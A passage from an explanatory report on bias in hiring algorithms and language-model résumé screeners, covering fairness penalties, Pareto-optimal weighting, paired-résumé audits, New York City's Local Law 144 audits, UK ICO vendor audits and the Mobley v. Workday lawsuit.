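| 0.3 | .543 | .41 | .68 | .45 | .24 |
| 1 | .521 | .24 | .81 | .64 | .33 |
| 3 | .501 | .13 | .90 | .79 | .38 |
| 100 | .482 | .05 | .96 | .92 | .42 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap and preserved most of the model's validity. It also shrank the gap between applicants over and under 40 from .52 to .03. The sample stayed the same throughout. By comparison, rebalancing the training data in Hickman and colleagues' experiment raised the best model's Black/White ratio by about .03. The two studies had different employers and labels, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is very large.

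Rottman and colleagues also tried deleting the predictors that contributed most to group differences relative to their usefulness. Removing 4,000 of them narrowed the Black–White gap to .07 but reduced validity to .418. Deleting a word discards all its information about performance, whereas the penalty can reduce the word's weight and adjust the others to compensate.

The last column of the table agrees with Zhang and colleagues. As the score gap closed, overprediction for Black employees tripled, from .13 to .42 standard deviations. The formula from selection testing gives almost the same final figure. Black employees' ratings averaged .44 standard deviations below White employees' ratings, so with a validity of .482 and a score gap of .046,

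average overprediction = .444 − .482 × .046 = .42

Once the scores no longer differ, nearly the whole gap in ratings turns into predictive bias.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams agree that a penalty can greatly reduce adverse impact, and that it creates predictive bias when the groups' recorded performance differs. They disagree about how serious that bias is. Zhang and colleagues call it the definition of unfairness in selection science. Rottman and colleagues reply, in effect, that it depends on why the ratings differ. Overprediction measured against the ratings is desirable if the raters were biased, but a real drawback if the ratings were accurate. With only one rating question and no objective measure of teaching, their data can't settle whether the raters were biased.

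Reducing group differences also seems to have lowered accuracy less in the HireVue study, probably because the model had more predictors. With thousands of words to choose from, a trainer can often find another one that predicts performance about as well with a smaller group difference, but five tests offer few substitutes. The HireVue figures also have weaknesses. The study could measure validity only among people who were hired, and an algorithm inferred each applicant's ethnicity from their name and a still from the video. The company reported that the algorithm was right 87% of the time. Because the study reports averages for whole groups, it doesn't show how many strong Black candidates would have lost an offer because of the penalty.

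The law is less certain than the mathematics. Rottman and colleagues argue that the penalty avoids disparate treatment because the finished model doesn't use applicants' group membership. But if Zhang and colleagues are right about what such a model approximates, it gives applicants higher scores for having a résumé typical of a minority group. A rejected applicant could describe this as scoring by race through proxies.

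### Pareto-optimal weighting

An employer that uses only a few selection methods can choose the compromise directly, by deciding how much each method counts. A set of weights is Pareto-optimal if no other set would improve one goal without making another worse. Take the structured interview and the cognitive test from Sackett and colleagues' estimates, and assume that scores on the two have a correlation of .20 within each group. Different weights then give these results:

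| Weight on interview : test | Validity | Black–White score gap (d) | Ratio if 50% of White applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview only | .42 | .23 | .82 |
| 3 : 1 | .47 | .44 | .66 |
| 2 : 1 | .48 | .52 | .60 |
| 1 : 1 | .47 | .66 | .51 |
| Test only | .31 | .79 | .43 |

Equal weights and using the test alone are both mistakes here, because 2 : 1 gives higher validity and a smaller gap than either. The first three rows are Pareto-optimal (as long as no method gets a negative weight), so an employer has to choose between them according to how much validity it will give up for a smaller gap. Only the interview on its own meets the four-fifths rule.

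According to the third study by Zhang and colleagues, earlier research found that Pareto-optimal weights could increase the share of minority hires, at most doubling it, without changing expected job performance. Gains this large are possible when the original weights were poor, like the equal weights in the table. The study extends the method from two goals to three, such as validity, group differences and cost, and provides an online tool for calculating the weights.

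Simple weights are easier to inspect than a formula with thousands of words, but they can produce the same predictive bias. If the performance gap between Black and White workers is .41, as assumed earlier, the 2:1 mix would overpredict Black workers' performance by about .16 standard deviations. Using the interview alone would meet the four-fifths rule but raise the overprediction to .31.

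## What do tests of language models as résumé screeners show?

Suppose Marlow gives up on building its own screener. Instead, it sends each résumé to a general-purpose language model with the job description, asks for a score out of 100, and interviews everyone who gets at least 70. It doesn't use its 10,000 old records. Because Marlow hasn't trained a model, it has no training data for a rule to cover, and the company that did train the model wasn't trying to collect a sample of job applicants.

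Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers adapt it with curated examples of good answers, and often with people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. A requirement for representative training data would have to define "representative" differently for each stage.

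Pretraining text doesn't have one row per applicant, so it could match Marlow's applicants either in who wrote it or in whom it describes. Either match would do little to rule out bias. If half of the sentences about telephone agents were about women, as half of Marlow's applicants are, those sentences could still describe the men as ambitious and the women as patient. Outsiders can also rarely check what text a model was trained on. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, and only those in the Olmo-3 family had fully open training data.

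Post-training data is easier to count. In the safety part of Olmo-3's post-training data, 5.8% of the 110,295 conversations mention gender, 5.1% mention race and 4.6% mention disability. But it isn't clear what these shares should match. A conversation about disability shows the model how to respond to a request, and doesn't represent a disabled applicant the way a row in Marlow's spreadsheet would.

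The word "representative" fits test data best, because Marlow can test the model on a sample of its own applicants. Test data may also be the only data the requirement covers, if paragraph 6 of Article 10 applies to a screener like this one.

### Identical résumés with different names

Most tests of these models are paired-résumé audits, modeled on field experiments with human recruiters. Researchers give a model applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and can automate this to repeat it tens of thousands of times.

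Early audits gave mixed results. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) studied software that searches a pile of résumés for those closest to a job description. The software favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models from 2023, including GPT-4, were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, though most of the models recommended paying her less.

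Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of applicants. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. They asked each model about one applicant at a time, requiring a yes or no answer on whether to offer a phone interview, which gave 24,024 complete pairs per model.

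GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them it passed only the White-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of White names. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points in the field experiment on large US employers whose design Gao and colleagues copied.

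None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing many models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

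Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. If a model passed 53% of Black-named applicants and 50% of White-named ones, the adverse impact ratio would be .94. If a strict cut-off lowered those pass rates to 5% and 2%, the same three-point gap would give a ratio of .40. Favouring one race would be disparate treatment however small the gap.

The average also doesn't show how often a name changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). The two figures imply that it favoured the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White-named applicant in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancelled out in the group average, but that doesn't help an applicant rejected because of her name.

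For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiafu An and colleagues shuffled the work histories, degrees and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level positions into about 361,000 fictitious résumés, and gave each one a name at random. Five models then scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five scored women higher than men and that most scored Black men lower than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below.

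Those fractions of a point matter only near a cut-off. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, they raised Black women's chances of passing by 1.7 percentage points and White women's by 1.4, and lowered Black men's by 1.4. An audit that compared only Black with White applicants would have averaged the gain for Black women with the loss for Black men.

The two audits found opposite biases in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The résumés, the instructions and possibly the model version also differed, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal. Still, neither bias seems to be a fixed property of the model.

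### Does the bias come from pretraining or post-training?

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training moved the models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and later toward neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this hypothesis. They favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. The hypothesis is reasonable, but this audit can't test it because it didn't vary the training. Newer models also differ in their pretraining text and size, GPT-3.5-turbo had been through post-training too, and the older generation consists of a single model.

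Wang and colleagues come closer to a test, because some developers publish a model both before and after post-training. They compared ten such pairs. Each model chose between two candidates for the same job, in 70,800 comparisons covering 177 occupations. The candidates differed in their qualifications, and each résumé stated the person's sex, race and whether they had a disability. A regression then separated the weight that the model gave to each of these details. The effects on a candidate's odds of selection, worked out from the changes that Wang and colleagues report, are roughly:

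| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 2% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 3% lower | 8% lower |

Human employers behave quite differently, so a model trained on human text has not simply copied human hiring. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled ones.

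Post-training may account for less of the bias than the table suggests. Before it, the models' choices were nearly unrelated to the candidates' qualifications, and a model that picks almost at random can't show much bias. Post-training multiplied the weights on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5, the weights on being female or Black by about 5, and the weight on disability by about 2.5. Much of the increase in the demographic weights may mean that the models had started to respond to what was in the résumé. Some of the associations could have been there since pretraining.

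Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, made the same kind of comparison with ten other pairs of models and 76 occupations. They signalled age through graduation dates and found that post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their earlier versions to call back applicants over 45. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. For Olmo, whose developers also publish intermediate versions, the shift came from supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The same step brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants on their skills and experience, so a developer who left it out would lose that improvement.

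Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. Bone and colleagues found that systemic exclusion, in which one employer after another rejects the same person, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among post-trained models, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's age, race and sex. If Marlow's competitors all use similar models, someone Marlow's screener wrongly rejects has fewer other places to try.

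Bone and colleagues cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025), who found that pretraining data had the largest influence on language models' biases and post-training a secondary one.

Wang and colleagues' results hint that more representative data might help. In Olmo-3's safety data, conversations about how people perceive or treat a group were 22% rarer for disability than for gender, and 33% rarer than for race. Conversations that argue for a group's equal standing were 34% and 40% rarer, respectively. Disability was also the only one of the three characteristics that the models penalised. This fits the idea that a group does worse when post-training data covers it less, but it is a correlation across three characteristics in one model family's data, and disability differs from the other two in other ways. For example, employers may have to adapt a job for a disabled employee.

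Neither study tested whether changing the training data would change a model's hiring decisions. Researchers could test this directly by post-training two copies of one model, adding conversations about disability for only one of them, and then giving both the same résumés. Parihar and colleagues' gender-swapping experiment changed the data in a similar way but didn't test choices between applicants.

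Even if the experiment worked, developers still wouldn't know how much material on disability to add. Olmo-3's safety data has more conversations supporting equality for racial groups than for disabled people, and most post-trained models now favour Black candidates over identical White ones. Adding enough material on disability might turn the penalty for disabled candidates into an advantage, which would also be unequal treatment.

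### Job adverts, instructions and the order of candidates

An employer can change a language model's decisions by rewording the job advert, without changing any training data. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, showed this by having six small open models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, from 1 to 10. Half of the 40 invented adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". In a second experiment, 20 pairs of adverts for the same jobs either welcomed under-represented candidates or asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

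| Candidate | Collaborative advert | Competitive advert |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.53 | 6.72 |
| Men | 7.11 | 6.85 |
| | **Inclusive advert** | **"Cultural fit" advert** |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

Competitive wording lowered women's scores by 0.8 points and had no significant effect on men's. In the second experiment, "cultural fit" wording lowered Black candidates' scores by 2.20 points and White candidates' by 1.00. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty on non-White candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of advert. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed a large advantage that the inclusive wording had given to everyone else. The effects may be smaller in a real screener, because the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the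 candidate profiles stated sex or race outright. If Marlow has a similar problem, its source is an advert that Marlow's managers wrote.

Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither telling models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion nor asking them to give reasons reliably reduced differences in how they treated men and women. Asking for reasons did make the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. If Marlow asked for reasons to make decisions easier to review, it could end up with a much stricter screener.

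When a model compares candidates side by side, the order in which they are presented can matter more than their sex. *Fragile preferences* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman. It picked the woman 54.8% of the time, but it picked whoever was in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. Marlow could shuffle the order so that no group benefits from it on average, but each applicant's chances would then depend heavily on the shuffle.

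### Can an audit's design decide its result?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, suspected that audit results conflict partly because the audits use different questions. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. Only the names signalled race and sex. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned between groups was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

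In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, Black-named applicants came out 0.2 percentage points behind White-named ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 of a place. That effect is 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest effect for any demographic group (0.049), but the study wasn't precise enough to show that position matters more.

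Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual method of comparing identical applications from candidates of different races. The models ranked four such candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby. When asked afterwards what either kind of request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. A tie between obviously identical applications is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a normal pile of résumés, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on the hidden version.

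To test their method, the researchers planted biases in the triage rankings. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so the study can't rule out very small biases. It also can't rule out bias in jobs unlike those it covered, since it used only 12 basic applications for each field.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, tested 18 models at about the same time and got a different result. In his hiring test, every model favoured Black applicants over White ones, by an average of 1.14 points out of 100. Women scored 0.37 points higher than men, and people with degrees scored 2.13 points higher than those without. The most likely reason is that Chupilkin told the models each applicant's race and sex in plain words ("young Black woman"), while Vohra and Ravikiran let them infer both from a name. Few employers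 would give a model such a description, so the results with names are probably a better guide for Marlow.

Chupilkin's ratings also show why an average gap can be hard to interpret. He tested only one job, a manager's post, and the applicant met every essential requirement. White men without degrees averaged 92.71 and Black women with degrees 96.37. With a cut-off of 70, nearly all of them would get an interview. If so many people applied that Marlow interviewed only those scoring 95 or more, the same gap could exclude a large share of the white men.

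### Real applicants

Even a carefully designed paired-résumé audit measures only something close to disparate treatment. It can't measure adverse impact, because real groups of applicants differ in more than their names.

Marlow's language model might ignore names completely but take off points for netball and for a year out of work. In a paired audit, the man's and the woman's résumés would both include netball and the year out of work, so they would get the same score. Among Marlow's real applicants, women are more likely to have each of these on their résumés, so the model might pass 60% of the men and 43% of the women. The audit would find no difference in scores, but Marlow would fail the four-fifths rule.

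In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested directly for adverse impact. They took about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and had nine language models score how well each candidate fitted the job. They knew each candidate's self-reported race and sex but didn't give this information to the models. A candidate passed if their score was at or above the model's median.

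For each model, the researchers divided the lowest pass rate of any racial group by the highest. These ratios ran from .64 to .81, and only one model reached .80. GPT-4o passed women and men at almost equal rates (a ratio of .997), but it passed 59% of Native American candidates and 77% of Asian candidates, a ratio of .77. Its pass rate for Black candidates was .96 times its rate for White candidates, so an audit limited to those two groups would have missed the widest gap. When the researchers combined race with sex, every language model fell below .80 for at least one group.

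All four researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they were comparing the language models with their own product. That product had a lowest racial ratio of .957 and was also more accurate, ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. However, "successful" meant that the candidate had reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job, and Eightfold had trained its model on hiring data. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on employers' decisions predicts them better, and if those decisions were biased, matching them is not an advantage.

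The ratios can't show why the groups' pass rates differed. The language models may have picked up proxies that have nothing to do with the work, or some groups may have applied more often for jobs that didn't suit their experience. To tell these apart, someone would have to know how well the candidates would have performed.

### Do language models pick the better applicant?

A screener can treat names equally and still fail to pick the stronger applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the better qualified of two applicants. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote résumés that met exactly the requirements listed in 186 real job adverts. The researchers then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was better by design. The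 nine models tested, including the two that wrote the résumés, could pick either applicant or decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better on the résumés it had written than on Gemini's.

| Model | Picked the better résumé, one difference | Picked the better résumé, three differences | Share of errors in which it picked the weaker résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 7% |
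| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 6% |

Most models rarely chose the weaker applicant. Their most common mistake was declining to choose when they should have picked someone. An employer could send those cases to a recruiter, but a screener that must rank every applicant can't decline, and applicants near a cut-off tend to differ by only one qualification or so.

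When two résumés were equally good and signalled race and sex through awards and memberships, the models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time and the other three groups an average of 24% of the time. Castleman and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to choose well is separate from whether it treats groups equally. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at spotting the stronger résumé but still selected groups unequally when it had to choose, while GPT-5 did almost as well with negligible differences between groups.

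These results are probably optimistic. With real résumés posted online, the models picked the better résumé less often, by an average of 9 percentage points. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) also reports that a model can be comparatively good at recognising stronger applicants and still change its decision when the same qualifications are presented differently.

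Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same method to assess whether a model is ready for use in a particular company. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and tested four open models with six ways of asking for a judgement, such as a yes or no, a score out of 100 or a comparison of two candidates. Scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications best, while yes-or-no decisions sometimes didn't change at all. One model lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it shortlisted the applicant every time with either version of the résumé.

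Order again affected the models' choices when they compared two résumés. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half of the time when it came first. Scores also weren't interchangeable across models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so Marlow could unintentionally change who gets an interview if it switched models and kept its cut-off of 70.

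Roy and colleagues also added surnames to the résumés, some of them associated with castes and tribes that India's constitution protects. They found no significant difference in scores overall, but individual scores could differ sharply. Two otherwise identical IT applicants, Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, scored 55 and 78. The researchers looked for such cases afterward, and in others the difference ran in the opposite direction, so these cases are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

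Castleman and colleagues use "validity" in a narrower sense than psychologists do. Their test shows whether a model can recognise when one résumé meets more of the stated requirements than another, while a selection psychologist would want to know whether applicants with higher scores do better work. None of these studies measured applicants' performance on the job.

Marlow could use its archive for this by having the language model score the original applications of people it hired and comparing those scores with the calls each person later resolved. It could then use Cleary's test to compare men with women. But four fifths of the people in the archive are men, so Marlow may have hired too few women for the test to detect a difference.

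## What is known about the screeners employers use?

Researchers can send a language model thousands of invented résumés, but they can rarely do this with the screening software that employers buy. The vendor controls access, each employer chooses its own settings, and applicants usually learn only that they didn't get an interview. Most public evidence about these products therefore comes from figures that employers must publish, audits that vendors agreed to, and lawsuits.

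### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out what the auditor must calculate.

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Each group's adverse impact ratio, or "impact ratio" in the rules, is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer must post the rates and ratios on its website, along with the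 number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so Marlow could publish a ratio of .30 for its New York applicants and keep using its screener without violating that law.

The figures also describe only the people the tool has evaluated. An employer doesn't have to disclose whose records the model learned from, what label it learned to predict or what its objective was. If Marlow published its ratio of .72 for women, readers couldn't tell whether the cause was a shortage of women in the training data, the recruiters' prejudices or a difference in the applicants' qualifications.

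The median is a convenient standard for auditors but an unrealistic one, because employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to Marlow and women's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of the men and 45% of the women will score above the median, a ratio of .82. If Marlow sets its cut-off so that only a tenth of the men pass, 6.3% of the women will pass and the ratio will be .63, but Marlow will still publish .82.

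An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, provided it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose Marlow passes 60 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women, and a larger company passes 450 of 900 men and 495 of 900 women. The pooled audit would show pass rates of 51% for men and 54% for women, even though Marlow's own rates fail the four-fifths rule for women.

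### The published ratios

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. This produced 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers, vendors and other organisations. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the assessment company Aon Consulting in 2024. They therefore have an interest in the subject, but the team has published its data and code.

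In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below .80. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four fifths of the White rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

An earlier study sounds much more reassuring. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above .80. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below .80, then 61% of audits would contain at least one that did. (Real ratios within an audit aren't independent, so this is only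 a rough check.)

Some low ratios also mean little because the group is small. In the city's worked example, the screener selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of .789. Selecting one more would raise it to .90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids this noise but can hide how a tool treats small groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants often had no published ratio for this reason.

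A more serious problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter:

lowest possible rate = known passes ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (known passes + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

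Suppose Marlow passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of .90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the screener rejected them all, the women's pass rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio .60. If it passed them all, the women's pass rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63% and the ratio 1.27.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below .80. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could be. A published ratio of .90 may therefore be weak evidence that a tool treats groups equally, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact.

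Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants' results, which the rules allow when an employer has too few real results for a statistically meaningful audit. In one case the scores came from a random number generator, and in another every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such audits can't show how the tool treats applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues also noticed identical results in reports from different employers. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted some results from the same analyses of HireVue's software. The law permits employers to pool their data, so this isn't necessarily a violation. But someone applying to Pfizer can't tell how much of the audit describes Pfizer's applicants.

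Local Law 144 doesn't require a comparison with human recruiters either. A screener with an impact ratio of .75 might be an improvement on recruiters whose ratio was .60. Cowgill, and Li and colleagues, could make this comparison with real applicants only because a company cooperated. They also knew what the label was, so they could explain their results, which nobody can do from impact ratios alone.

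### How many employers comply?

Wright and colleagues had students spend up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching their websites for audits and for the notices that applicants must receive. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that 267 of these employers had jobs open in New York City at the time. Among those 267, the students found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%).

The other 95% may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If Marlow said that its recruiters gave the score and their own reading of the résumé equal weight, it wouldn't need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is exempt or ignoring the law. The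 published audits may also be unusually favourable, since an employer that disliked its results could change how it used the tool and publish nothing.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. The city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. When they tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

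Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Researchers already knew that all 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison provides little evidence about employers that published none, which may well comply less.

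The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) nevertheless advises employers not to treat limited enforcement as a sign of low risk. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but the audits still wouldn't have to show where a disparity came from, because the law doesn't require it.

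### Audits with inside access

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has seen more of how vendors build their products. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that develop or provide recruitment software, with their consent. Auditors read design documents, interviewed technical staff, and reviewed how the companies had trained and tested their models. The ICO published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The audits didn't cover generative AI, so they are a poor guide to screeners built on language models.

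Most of the vendors knew that imbalances in their training data could cause bias, but not all had sampled their data to make it representative of the relevant population. Some had instead tried to remove demographic information and proxies, and others had accepted the risk and done nothing.

One company had built a large database of potential candidates from public profiles and purchased data. It randomly split the database into training and test sets without checking whether either set was representative. A random split gives both sets roughly the same mix of people, so if older workers were scarce in the database, they would also be scarce in the test set, and testing might not reveal how badly the model performed for them. A rule on representative data could correct this kind of fault, and the ICO could find it because it saw how the company had handled its data.

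The ICO also recommended that vendors label data accurately, especially in unusual cases. This would catch a successful applicant mistakenly recorded as rejected, but not necessarily a recruiter's biased decision that was recorded correctly. Vendors' accuracy tests, which compared a model's output with "expected results", may also miss such bias if those results are past recruiters' choices.

One vendor did not formally test its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". The tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change. The ICO considered "better than random" too low a standard for software that makes decisions without human involvement.

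Many vendors tested for adverse impact, often using the four-fifths rule. When they found a problem, they typically reduced the weight of the predictors responsible or removed them. This can narrow a gap in selection rates whatever caused it, so a vendor can fix the gap without finding out whether the fault was in the sample or the labels.

Several vendors guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking. The ICO concluded that such guesses aren't accurate enough to monitor bias. Such errors tend to make the gap in pass rates between groups look smaller. For example, suppose that software wrongly classes 70 of Marlow's 700 majority applicants as minority and 120 of the 300 minority applicants as majority, and that its errors are unrelated to who passes.

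| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, actual | 700 | 420 | 60.0% |
| Minority, actual | 300 | 135 | 45.0% |
| Majority, guessed from names | 750 | 432 | 57.6% |
| Minority, guessed from names | 250 | 123 | 49.2% |

The true ratio is .75, but Marlow would calculate .85 and conclude that its screener met the four-fifths rule.

The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. But vendors that agree to an audit may be more careful than those that don't, so the industry as a whole could be worse.

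The ICO later gathered evidence from over 30 employers, and DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) says many of them didn't acknowledge that they were making automated decisions. An employer that doesn't think it makes automated decisions is unlikely to check them for bias. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* calls on employers to monitor fairness and bias more widely, but it is based on voluntary discussions, not an inspection of the employers' models.

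Vendors also commission audits. Pymetrics, which assessed applicants with computer games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its software. Four Pymetrics employees co-wrote the resulting paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Pymetrics trained its models on an employer's current staff and promised to use only models that met the four-fifths rule in testing. The researchers checked the code and concluded that it applied the rule as promised. They did not test whether the people the software selected were better at the job. The researchers had unusually good access, but a check on selection rates can lead a company to discard a model with unequal rates without learning whether the current staff were too few, too alike or chosen by a biased manager.

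Many of the New York audits are commissioned too, and some draw stronger conclusions than their data support. The auditing firm BABL AI passed Eightfold's matching software, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of the applicants the software had evaluated. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. The city's rules forbid an auditor to have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to avoid reporting unfavorable results.

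### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence it would not volunteer. *Mobley v. Workday* is one of the first to challenge the use of AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued Workday, which supplies personnel software to employers, for race, age and disability discrimination. According to Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening features reflect employers' biases and flawed training data.

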